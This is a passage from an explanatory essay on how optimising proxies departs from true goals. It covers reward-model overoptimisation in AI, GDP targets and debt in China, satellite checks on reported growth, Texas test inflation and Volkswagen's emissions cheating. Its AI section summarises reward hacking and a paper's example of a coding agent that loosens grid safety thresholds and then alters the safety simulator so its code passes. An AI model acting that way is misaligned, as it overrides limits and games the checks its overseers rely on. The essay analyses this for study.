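Their theoretical model explains why the returns are so poor. It treats the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With N comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in G can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pN)})

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question asked. N comparisons involve at most 2N different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The best an optimiser can do is pick the best relevant answer among those 2N, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The useful divergence grows as log N, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles it.

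In this model, G can stall without falling. If the proxy is the best possible estimate of G from the data, average G rises by as much as the average proxy score, and pressure beyond the limit has no effect on G. The falls in the experiments therefore suggest that trained proxies overrate some of the answers that optimisation finds.

### Other shapes, and how often the goal falls

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible shapes for the curve of G against pressure. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The shape depends on whether G increases or decreases with the proxy score at the bottom and at the top of the proxy's range. For instance, if G increases at the bottom and decreases at the top, the curve should rise and then fall.

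The curve can turn more than once even when G is bounded, although they claim it can't. If G rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases, the curve can do the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar double rise in numerical calculations with one kind of skewed error, though they weren't sure the calculations were reliable.

Optimising a proxy can make the goal fall even if the proxy is wrong in only a small part of its range. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, the proxy agreed with the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Enough sampling made the true reward fall even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of 60,000 answers.

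Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for falls in the true reward across thousands of small decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid. They drew a true reward at random, mixed it with another random reward to make proxies of varying quality, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems, but the result shows that the true reward can fall without language models or cheating.

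They explain this geometrically, representing each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the first stretch improves both, but sliding along a face can then make the true reward worse.

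A two-variable example shows how a goal can rise and then fall while its measure keeps rising. The measure is M = x + y and the goal is G = 3y − x, where x can't exceed 2 and y can't exceed 1. Starting from zero, the optimiser raises x and y equally until both are 1, which raises M and G from 0 to 2. It can then raise only x, so M climbs to 3 while G drops to 1. The formulas stay the same throughout, and G starts to fall because y, the only variable that increases both M and G, has reached its limit.

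The same picture gives a rule for early stopping, or ending optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum. A designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, the true angle is about 63° and the steepest rate is 1.41, so setting θ to the true angle gives a threshold of 1.26. The gain per unit is 1.41 on the first stretch and 1 on the second, so the designer correctly stops at the corner. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40° would get a threshold of 0.91 and continue past the corner.

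With a correct limit, the rule prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem, because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle. If the goal in the example had been x + 2y, which is only 18° from M, stopping at the corner would have achieved 3 out of a possible 4, so the optimiser should have gone on.

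### A fixed objective and a very capable optimiser

In all these experiments, the optimiser has limited reach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by contrast, considers an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the best way to maximise a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and the designers set it before the agent learns about its environment.

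An agent that ignores both its environment and its designers' wishes, such as a robot controlled by an untrained network, mostly falls over and leaves the world as it was. An agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary objective also ignores the designers' wishes, but it may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. In the paper, a result counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V, which lies between the average values these two agents achieve. Catastrophic results can therefore include ones that are merely worse than having no working agent.

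The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward, in bits:

information ≥ D(V, v)/p

Here v is roughly the value from pursuing an arbitrary objective, plus an allowance for its variability. D(V, v) is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities V and v. The last term, p, is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that chance is highest.

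The division by p arises because the designers don't know which outcomes will be achievable. If all outcomes were sorted into a million groups and only one group would turn out to be achievable, the designers would need to identify a good outcome in every group. Describing one good future in detail wouldn't help if that future turned out to be impossible.

The size of the minimum depends a lot on the inputs. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset provide far less than the minimum. But 2.3 billion bits is less than 300 megabytes, and any information a proxy gets about people's wishes from ordinary text counts towards the total. The paper suggests a much larger requirement, of perhaps terabytes for each of millions or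 billions of outcomes. That is the information needed to describe particular outcomes in full, whereas D reflects the information needed to identify any acceptable one. For D to reach a terabyte, v would need trillions of zeros between the decimal point and its first non-zero digit.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. People constantly generalise from one outcome to similar ones, so a second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value. The minimum is then large only if a capable agent could rarely reach any given group. According to the paper, this condition still holds because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances. But if one broad group, such as "the power stays on and nobody interferes with the controls", is both good and nearly always achievable, p is close to 1 and the minimum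 is only a few bits.

The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is achievable. But people's preferences developed in the existing world, and many of them concern keeping parts of it intact. The theorem also restricts objectives to outcomes, so designers can't tell the agent to leave certain controls alone. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could correct the objective after seeing this, but the theorem covers only objectives that they never update.

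These assumptions also explain why pressure can be catastrophic here but merely useless in Aouad and colleagues' model. Their optimiser starts by choosing answers without regard to quality, so there are no existing gains in quality to lose. In the grid example, the starting state already has many good features that the objective leaves out, and a capable agent can destroy them while pursuing the objective.

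Goldilocks' Law, the paper's theorem about limited capability, applies to an agent that is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed behaviour. Some combination of proxy and pressure level does better than that behaviour, no matter how few bits the designers can supply, provided that the equally good uninformed options sometimes differ in how well they turn out. But the designers might not find that combination, and the improvement might be tiny.

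### What mild pressure can reveal

Gao and colleagues successfully predicted the result for n = 60,000, which shows that extrapolation can work. But they had the right family of curve and used the same models and method throughout. Data from mild pressure are much less useful when the failure comes from outputs that hardly ever appear without pressure.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The good one has a true quality of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62, and appears 49% of the time. The mediocre one has a quality of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0.48, and also appears 49% of the time. The bad one has a quality of only 0.4 but the highest proxy score, 0.64, and appears 2% of the time. When outputs appear at these rates, the correlation between proxy score and quality is still 0.88.

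With best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.74 with one candidate to 0.84 with four, because the proxy is good at rejecting the mediocre output. It then declines, falling below 0.74 at 19 candidates and reaching 0.47 at 100. A developer who tried one, two, three and four candidates would see improvement every time, and one who inspected 50 unselected outputs would have a 36% chance of never seeing the bad one. Inspecting the outputs that the proxy scores highest would reveal the problem much sooner, as long as the developer could judge their quality without relying on the proxy.

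## How does GDP part from the welfare it is taken to stand for?

To calculate GDP, statisticians count only finished goods and services, such as a loaf of bread but not the flour in it, to avoid counting anything twice. They add up what households consume, what firms and governments invest, what governments spend on services such as schooling, and exports minus imports. Real GDP is adjusted to remove the effect of price changes. Its growth rate is roughly the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. If a good makes up 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2% to real GDP.

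GDP leaves out a lot that people value. A restaurant meal adds its full price, but the same meal cooked at home adds only the cost of the ingredients. The economist Philip Trammell also lists free software, leisure and good weather, and notes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that statisticians could in principle fix these omissions by asking people how much money they would accept to go without each thing. GDP also includes spending that may do nobody any good, such as the full cost of a new bridge that nobody crosses.

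The American government began estimating national income, a close relative of GDP, because it needed data for planning. According to BEA's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), an official history, Senator Robert La Follette requested the figures in 1932 because he wanted more federal spending to end the Great Depression and too little was known about where it should go. The Department of Commerce brought in the economist Simon Kuznets to plan the study and write the report, *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), in which he warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". In 1937 he wrote that it would be valuable to have estimates that subtracted whatever did people a "dis-service", such as spending on armaments. According to the economist Diane Coyle, quoted in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, his view lost because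 welfare was "a peacetime luxury".

GDP is still a useful guide to welfare. People in countries with a high GDP per person tend to live longer, and more of them can read. Even Trammell, a severe critic, says that anyone about to be dropped into a random country should almost always hope for one with a higher GDP. Economists rarely propose that governments maximise GDP, and they devised many of the alternatives themselves. William Nordhaus and James Tobin published one in 1972 that counted leisure and housework and subtracted the drawbacks of city life.

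### How large the gap is without any targets

To measure the gap between GDP and welfare, Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine someone who will live as a random resident of some country, without knowing how rich, hardworking or long-lived they will be. The country's welfare relative to the United States is the fraction of American consumption that would make this person just as willing to live in the United States instead. If that fraction is 92% for France, welfare in France is 92% of the American level.

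In the simplest version of their model, the value of a life in a given country is:

e × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure and σ² measures how unequal consumption is. The constant ū sets how much an extra year of life is worth. The model uses the logarithm of consumption because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have a lot, which is also why inequality lowers welfare. For example, someone with an even chance of consuming 50 or 150 is as well off as someone certain to consume 87.

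The figures for France and the United States, mostly from 2005, show how much this can matter:

| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per person (US = 100) | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy in years | 80 | 77 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 |
| Inequality (standard deviation of log consumption) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Welfare (US = 100) | 92 | 100 |

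Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each add about 10 points to the French figure. Western Europe as a whole has about 67% of American income but 85% of American welfare. Most developing countries are further behind the United States in welfare than in income, because shorter lives alone reduce their welfare by 15% to 50%.

Across the 13 countries that Jones and Klenow studied in most detail, GDP per person and welfare have a correlation of 0.98, yet the median deviation between them is about 35%. The correlation is high because incomes differ so much between countries. France has 67% of US GDP per person but 92% of US welfare, and a gap of that size hardly affects the correlation if other countries are at 5% or 10%. So GDP can reliably separate rich countries from poor ones and still be a bad guide to whether the French are much worse off than Americans.

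GDP can also understate progress. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare on this measure grew by an average of 3.1% a year, while income grew by 2.1%. Rising life expectancy added more than a percentage point to annual welfare growth nearly everywhere except sub-Saharan Africa.

This welfare measure is a proxy too. It applies one set of preferences to everyone and leaves out illness, public safety, political freedom and the natural environment. Later research on air quality found that leaving out the environment can substantially overstate or understate a country's relative welfare. For very poor countries, the result also depends on how the model values years lost to early death. The main version values them at the country's own living standards, so living 50 years instead of 80 makes surprisingly little difference, which Jones and Klenow themselves say seems extreme.

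None of these gaps is evidence of proxy failure, because GDP would leave out French leisure even if no official had ever tried to raise GDP. To show that targeting did harm, a researcher needs a place with officials under pressure to raise GDP, evidence of how they responded, and signs that GDP then became a worse guide to welfare. China comes closest to providing all three.

### How China's targets reach local officials

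The economist David Yang counts at least sixty governments besides China's that set growth targets, although he says it is unclear how many of them link the targets to officials' careers. China's central government announces a national target each March. The target then passes down through a bureaucracy that SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a Stanford research brief, describes as having five tiers: central government, provinces, cities, counties and townships. Each level below the centre sets its own target after negotiating with the level above.

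Local governments usually set higher targets than their superiors. Before 2010, the average provincial target was about 2 percentage points above the national one, and the average city target was about 2 points above the provincial one. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) explain in *Taming Cycles* that local leaders can miss a high target and still satisfy their superiors, and that a high target also puts pressure on their own subordinates. Yang, who commented on the paper, adds that missing a target must do officials some political harm, or competition between them would push targets ever higher.

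Higher authorities appoint local leaders, and economic growth is one of their main criteria. In *Growth at the Margin*, Chen (2025) followed the careers of more than 1,600 city party secretaries. A one-unit increase in the gap between actual and target growth raised the chance of promotion by 9–10%, and officials who met their targets were promoted about a year and a half earlier on average. Party loyalty, administrative skill and personal connections also count.

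Local governments raise their growth targets after a good year but are slow to lower them after a bad one, because a lower target can look like weakness. This mattered little while the economy was booming. Before 2008, national growth beat its target by more than 2 percentage points in almost every year. But growth slowed from 10.3% in 2010 to 6.1% in 2019 and was usually within half a point of the national target, while city targets stayed above national growth.

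### What regions do when they fall short

Chang and colleagues measured the pressure on a region by its "GDP gap", its actual growth minus its target. They then tested whether regions with larger shortfalls invested more in infrastructure, sold more land and borrowed more. Slow growth itself affects investment and land prices, so they controlled for actual growth, along with income, industrial structure, inflation and lasting differences between regions. In effect, they compared regions that grew equally fast but had set different targets. If two provinces both grow by 7%, but one aimed for 7% and the other for 8%, they should invest about the same amount unless targets affect investment.

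The province that fell a point short invested an extra 0.4% or so of its GDP in infrastructure, an estimate based on provincial data from 2004 to 2022. Among cities, a one-point shortfall was associated with extra land sales worth 0.07% of GDP and, in data from 2015 to 2022, extra debt worth 0.76% of GDP.

Local governments can raise GDP quickly by building infrastructure because they keep projects ready to start, and accounting rules let them count part of a project's value while it is still under construction. They agree their regular budgets with the central government at the start of the year, so to pay for more projects they sell state-owned land or borrow. Most of the extra borrowing went through local government financing vehicles, which are companies that cities set up to borrow on their behalf and whose debts don't appear in official government debt. The extra debt is larger than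 the extra infrastructure investment, and Chang and colleagues suggest that some of the money went to subsidies for firms and some to projects that enriched officials.

Provinces that hit their targets exactly also invested about 1.25% of GDP more than their shortfall or growth would predict, as one would expect if they were spending just enough to meet those targets.

It is harder to show that the targets caused the spending. Investment raises growth in the same year, so Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis using the previous year's growth. The infrastructure response rose to about 0.7% of GDP, and the debt response stayed close to its earlier value. But an ambitious mayor could still set a high target because of an existing plan to build a subway. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in another comment on the paper, finds its overall argument convincing but sees room for further work on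 cause and effect.

Chang and colleagues used these results to estimate how much debt the targets added between 2011 and 2019, a calm period after the financial-crisis stimulus and before the pandemic. The average city target exceeded national growth in every year, by a total of 18.4 percentage points. Multiplying this by 0.76 gives extra local debt of 14.0% of GDP. They call the estimate conservative because it leaves out borrowing by cities that met their targets.

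The evidence that shortfalls led to more borrowing is fairly good, but the 14% figure is a rough guess. The standard error of the 0.76 estimate implies a 95% range of roughly 0.05 to 1.5, which would put the extra debt anywhere from 1% to 27% of GDP. The regression also relates a city's total debt to its shortfall in the same year, whereas the 14% total is right only if every new shortfall adds another 0.76% that the city never pays back. Finally, the 18.4 points compare city targets with national growth, so the total would be smaller if cities reported faster growth than the country as a whole.

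The spending also did some good. It smoothed the business cycle and softened the slowdown, which presumably protected jobs, and China built more than 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway. If G includes stability, some of what officials did to raise M also served G. Yang adds that China had deflation in early 2025, which is a reason to doubt that its economy had too much demand. He also warns that abolishing the targets could remove a useful source of confidence and coordination without removing the distortions.

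### Did GDP become a worse guide?

Chang and colleagues also tested whether three other signs of economic health still rose with GDP growth: the revenue of listed companies, retail sales as a measure of household demand, and total factor productivity, which is the output that the amount of capital and labour doesn't explain. The table shows how much each rose, on average, with an extra point of local GDP growth. For the productivity result, both productivity and GDP growth are in standard deviations.

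| | 2002–2008 | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in company revenue | 1.77 | −0.07 |
| Growth in retail sales | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Productivity | 0.16 | 0.04 |

All three relationships were statistically significant in the first period, but none was in the second. Chang and colleagues conclude that GDP growth had become a less reliable sign of economic health. They suggest that each new road or railway brought smaller benefits than earlier ones, and that local government borrowing used up money that private firms could have invested more productively.

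The table makes the change look clearer than it is, because an estimate can lose its statistical significance without differing significantly from the earlier one. If we treat the two periods as independent, the estimate fell by about 2.1 standard errors for company revenue, 1.6 for retail sales and 1.0 for productivity, so only the fall for company revenue is significant by the usual standard. But all three estimates fell, which is some evidence of a real change.

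Other explanations have nothing to do with targets. Listed companies may have come to earn more of their revenue outside their home provinces, which would weaken the link with local GDP. Growth figures also varied less after 2010. If they contained as much error as before, the error would make up more of the variation and pull the estimates towards zero. Goodhart could compare the monetary aggregates that central banks targeted with others that they didn't, but no such comparison is possible here because every Chinese province has a growth target. A stronger test would be to check whether the link weakened most in the provinces with the most ambitious targets.

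The response to a shortfall doesn't seem to have changed much either. A province one point short of its target invested an extra 0.36% of GDP in 2004–2008 and 0.45% in 2009–2022, although neither estimate is very precise. SCCEI's summary implies that the response began only after 2010, which these figures don't support. The rewards for growth did not become stronger, and research cited by Chen and by Chang and colleagues suggests that they weakened. Most likely, the targets became harder to meet. When the economy was growing at 10% and the national target was 8%, officials had little reason to build things just to raise the growth figures.

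### Real activity and false reports

GDP could also have become less informative because officials made up the figures. Several provincial governments admitted in 2017 and 2018 that they had inflated theirs. Chang and colleagues think that false reporting alone could not have kept growth so smooth for so long. Rogoff is more suspicious of the official statistics, and points out that China currently bans people from questioning them, which limits what researchers there can safely publish.

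Chen tried to separate real production from false reports by comparing firms in cities that just met their targets with firms in cities that just missed. Output was higher where the city had just met its target, and so were energy use and pollution, which are harder to fake than sales. Chen estimates that more than 80% of the difference was real activity. But some of the extra goods went into inventories. A factory that makes steel nobody has ordered raises GDP honestly, since statisticians count unsold stock as investment. (City growth figures also bunch suspiciously just above their targets, and satellite images of lights at night offer a separate check on national figures.)

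Falsification still happens. In June 2026, the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency and a working group publicised three cases as part of a campaign on the "correct view of political performance". In the most elaborate, the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan, or about $417 million, according to *Just how far are China's local officials going* (Wei, 2026). The city charged three state-owned companies for 15 plots of land it had originally given them for free, recorded the payments as revenue, and then returned the money as compensation. It did this as many as 18 times with one plot. In Jiuquan, officials labelled a landscaping project as flood and pollution control to obtain 55.95 million yuan from government bonds.

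Officials in Nanning falsified the city's fiscal revenue, not its GDP. The case shows that local officials will invent figures to improve their records, but not that the growth figures are wrong.

When the government turned its attention to debt, local officials seem to have gamed the debt figures too. Beijing has been pressing local governments to pay off their hidden debts, and in September 2026 it publicised six cases of officials who had added to these debts or exaggerated how much they had repaid. According to *China Names and Shames Local Officials Over Hidden Debt Violations* (Cheng, 2026), the transport bureau in Yinchuan gave a bridge company 2.96 billion yuan to pay off debt. Officials reported the full amount as repaid, but about 1.8 billion had gone on running costs.

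The authorities chose these cases as warnings, so they can't show how common such practices are. The overstatements in the September cases add up to about 2.9 billion yuan, less than 0.05% of the 7.8 trillion yuan fall in reported hidden debt over the two years to the end of 2025. We can't judge from these cases whether the official total is nearly right or badly wrong.

### How growth can slow while people become better off

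The worry about China is that GDP rose faster than prosperity. Trammell argues that prosperity can also rise faster than GDP, even if nobody games GDP and statisticians measure every good perfectly.

He imagines an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People can only enjoy so much food, so as it becomes plentiful they spend a growing share of their money on music. Once music takes up 90% of spending, real GDP growth is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%, and it eventually falls to 1%. Food output still grows by 5% a year and people have music as well, so they are better off than they would have been without the invention, even though the economy appears to be stagnating.

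An economy's history can also affect its measured GDP. If string quartets later disappeared, people would have the same amount of food as if nobody had ever invented quartets. But real GDP would be lower than in an economy that had only ever produced food, because it would have grown more slowly while people were spending money on music and then fallen when the quartets disappeared.

These problems disappear if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending between goods in the same proportions however rich they are. Real consumption growth then exactly matches growth in a consistent measure of how well off people are. But real people don't spend this way. A billionaire spends a much smaller share of their money on basic food than a starving person does.

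Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well across countries and over time, but argues that it is a poor way to choose between possible futures. New goods may slow growth because researchers must divide their effort among more products, or because firms struggle to expand production of something they have just invented. However, some new products, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than old ones, and he doesn't estimate how often new goods slow growth on balance. His examples therefore show that growth and prosperity can move in opposite directions, but not that they usually do.

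He thinks the problem could become much larger if robots learn to produce everything. In one of his models, each good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already are. By then, people have moved their spending to newer and scarcer goods, so measured growth stays constant while they enjoy unlimited amounts of more and more things. In his central case, he still expects full automation to bring extremely fast GDP growth. But he gives a 50% chance that growth never exceeds about ten times its present rate. Most of that is the chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, holds GDP back before automation is complete. The rest is the chance that robots do everything and GDP growth still stays within that limit.

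## What traces does gaming leave in published figures?

Live rats without tails revealed that people were gaming the Hanoi bounty scheme, but someone who suspects a government or a school of gaming its figures often has little evidence except the figures. The two main ways to look for traces are to compare the published figures with an independent measure and to search them for patterns that honest reporting would rarely produce. Both methods can reveal an oddity, but investigators then have to work out its cause.

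### Reported growth and light at night

Places usually get brighter at night as their economies grow, and a government can't easily change what a satellite records. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses satellite measurements of night-time light to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

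The method doesn't need light to be an accurate measure of GDP. It only needs a given increase in light to go with the same increase in true GDP in autocracies and democracies. A simplified version of the equation is:

log GDP = b log L + cA + d(A × log L) + country effect + year effect

L is a country's average brightness and A is how autocratic its government is, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The country effect absorbs anything permanent about a country, such as a habit of leaving street lights on all night, and the year effect absorbs anything that changes for every country at once, such as a new satellite. When light rises by 1%, reported GDP rises by b% in a full democracy and by (b + d)% in a full autocracy, so exaggerated growth should show up in d.

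For example, suppose b is 0.3 and d is 0.105. When light grows by 10%, a democracy reports about 3% more GDP and an autocracy about 4%. If both economies really grew by 3%, the autocracy has overstated its growth by about 35%, which is Martinez's estimate. With the same overstatement, true growth of 2% a year is reported as 2.7%. Over 21 years, an economy that had really grown by 52% would appear to have grown by 75%.

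This test cannot detect exaggeration by a constant percentage. A government that overstates GDP by 20% every year still reports the correct growth rate, and the country effect absorbs the overstatement in the level.

Autocracies could show a steeper response to light without false reporting if they grow through activities that emit little light or have worse statisticians. In a 2018 draft, Martinez found that the gap remained after allowing for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and statistical capacity. It was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, in years of slow growth and in the year before an election.

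The most telling result concerns foreign aid. Countries below a certain income qualify for grants and cheap loans from an arm of the World Bank, which gives them a reason not to look richer than they are. Among poor countries that were eligible at first, the gap between autocracies and democracies appeared only after they had passed the income limit. (A country that has just passed the limit has usually also become richer, which may change how much light its economy emits, so this isn't a perfectly clean test either.)

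Martinez found the excess growth in investment and government spending, but not in household consumption, exports or imports. Trading partners keep their own records of trade, and household surveys can be used to check consumption, but figures for public spending come from the government itself. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocratic governments avoid inflating the figures that third parties can verify.

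However, public investment is also the part of GDP that a government can most easily actually increase, as Chinese cities do when they build infrastructure to meet a growth target. If these projects add less light than other activity of the same value, even accurate accounts would show some excess in public investment. Martinez reports that changes in the composition of GDP don't explain the gap, but finding the excess in public investment isn't enough to distinguish falsely reported spending from real spending on projects that emit little light.

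### What else could make the lights disagree

The size of the overstatement is less certain than its existence. The 2018 draft, which used data from 179 countries up to 2008, estimated that the most autocratic governments inflated their growth figures by 15% to 30%.

Night lights are also only a rough guide to economic growth. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) re-examines the data from the 2012 study that made night lights popular among economists. That study reported that its model explained 77% of the changes in GDP within countries over time. Most of this came from changes common to all countries in a given year, and without them the model explained 21%.

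The relation between light and GDP also varies from place to place. In the United States, light has been falling while GDP grows. Across 3,109 American counties, GDP rose when the lit area expanded, but hardly at all when areas that were already lit became brighter. In China, the response of GDP to light was 0.19 higher in metropolitan areas than elsewhere. In the example above, a smaller difference of 0.105 was enough to imply a 35% overstatement. Gibson and colleagues studied regions within countries and didn't test Martinez's claim, but their results make it harder to assume that GDP would respond to light in the same way in autocracies and democracies if every government reported it truthfully.

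Even random errors in the light data could create a gap between democracies and autocracies. Such errors make the measured response of GDP to light smaller, and Gibson and colleagues confirm that this happens with the older satellites, which supplied Martinez's data. Suppose the true response is 0.4 everywhere, and errors make up a third of the variation in measured light in democracies but only a tenth in autocracies, where light might change more from year to year. The measured responses would be 0.27 and 0.36, a difference of 35% even if no government lied. These shares are invented, and such errors wouldn't explain why the gap is missing from the trade figures or why it depends on eligibility for aid. But because errors alone could create a gap, the 35% shouldn't be read as a direct measurement of dishonesty.

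Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, accounted for differences between 132 countries by letting each have its own normal response to light. They describe their estimates of manipulation as markedly more conservative than Martinez's. In their results, however, using separate responses makes little difference to the role of democracy. For the same light, the most democratically accountable governments reported growth 2.1 percentage points lower than the least accountable ones when all countries shared one response, and 1.9 points lower when each had its own.

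Estimating a separate normal response for each government makes the test good at finding governments that exaggerate more at some times than at others, but bad at finding those that exaggerate steadily. If a government always exaggerates its growth by a third, for example, the test counts the exaggeration as part of that government's normal response.

Chan and colleagues also found signs of misreporting in democracies. Reported growth that light didn't explain tended to come before a rise in the government's popularity, and an extra 1% of such growth went with about 0.5% more people intending to vote for the ruling party. They conclude that manipulating the figures increases a government's support. But light probably misses some real growth, such as more work in offices that were already lit, and voters would reward a government for that too, producing much the same data. If democracies do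 exaggerate their growth, Martinez's 35% measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate.

None of these estimates can prove that a particular country manipulated its figures. When Martinez's 2018 draft applied its correction to China, the country's growth figure for 1992 to 2008 fell from more than 3.3 times the economy's original size to a little under 2.5 times. But that correction comes from an average over many autocracies, and China might have exaggerated its growth much more or much less than the average.

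Comparing cities within one country removes some of these problems, because they share a political system and accounting rules. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, compared reported GDP with night lights in 292 Chinese cities between 2011 and 2019, when local governments still calculated their own GDP. They estimate that cities overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points on average, and found the same figure using the central government's national GDP as the benchmark instead.

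They then looked at what happened when city governments began publishing economic news on WeChat, the Chinese social media platform. The gap between reported GDP and light narrowed in cities where residents often sued the government or left comments on its message boards, and widened in cities where they seldom did. An error in the light data would have no obvious reason to follow that pattern, whereas officials who feared exposure would. (The average effect across all cities was a fall of 0.49 points, which is too imprecise to mean much by itself.)

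All these comparisons can test whether GDP records economic activity, but not whether the activity did anybody any good. Making unwanted steel adds to both GDP and the light that satellites measure, so the satellite data will match the official figure even though welfare hasn't risen.

### Two tests of the same pupils

Schools allow a more direct comparison, because pupils often take both a test with consequences for their school and one without. In Texas in the 1990s, scores rose sharply on the state's high-stakes test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Some Texan pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carried no rewards or penalties for their schools.

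In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (RAND, October 2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared the gains on the two tests. Fourth-graders in Texas had improved significantly more in NAEP mathematics than fourth-graders nationally, but less than they had on TAAS. So some of the progress was probably real, but some of it didn't carry over to NAEP. Education Week (2000) reported that Klein and colleagues suggested many schools were spending a lot of class time on very specific preparation for TAAS.

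Comparing high-stakes and low-stakes tests works best with gains in scores. Pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. Suppose this always lowers their scores by 0.3 standard deviations. The low-stakes test then understates their level each year, but it still measures their improvement correctly because the same 0.3 is missing in both years. If the high-stakes score goes up by 0.5 standard deviations and the low-stakes score by 0.2, about 40% of the gain has carried over. The comparison is unreliable if effort changes, for instance because pupils grow tired of being tested and stop taking the low-stakes test seriously.

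The two tests may also cover different topics. If a state wants its pupils to learn fractions, tests fractions and gets better at teaching them, a national test with few questions on fractions will show a smaller gain even though nobody has gamed the state test. An analyst can check this by comparing results on the topics that both tests cover, preferably with questions in a format the pupils haven't practised. Pupils who can answer questions about fractions only in last year's format have mostly learned how to answer that test's questions.

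Researchers can disagree even about what the independent measure shows. Shortly before Klein and colleagues published their paper, another RAND team had praised Texas's gains on NAEP. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, Klein's team found only small NAEP gains, similar to those in the rest of the country. An analyst who accepts the earlier team's reading of NAEP would see much less inflation in the TAAS scores than one who accepts Klein's.

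### The same car in the laboratory and on the road

American regulators decide whether a car is clean enough by testing it on rollers in a laboratory, using a set driving pattern. Their goal is clean air, which depends on what the car emits in traffic. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable measuring equipment on three diesel cars and drove them around California. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, and slides from CAFEE (2019), their research centre at West Virginia University, identify them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

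On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the Passat 5 to 20 times as much. Yet both passed in the laboratory, where the Jetta emitted about half the permitted amount and the Passat a little over a third. The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

Some difference between road and laboratory emissions is normal, since real driving involves hills, wind and sudden acceleration. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a trip average three or four times the laboratory figure wouldn't be surprising. The gaps for the two Volkswagens were far larger. Cold engines couldn't explain them, because the laboratory test includes a cold start, while the researchers drove the road tests with warm engines, which normally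 pollute less. They had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

The BMW was a useful comparison because it used the same kind of exhaust treatment as the Passat but met the standard on most routes. On the hilly rural route, its emissions were about ten times the standard. A researcher who had tested only the BMW, and only in the hills, might have suspected cheating there too. Thompson and colleagues said that their conclusions applied only to the three vehicles they had tested.

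The road test showed that the laboratory result was a bad guide to these cars, but not why. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars' software to recognise an emissions test and to switch on full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company had sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts.

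### Bunching just above a target

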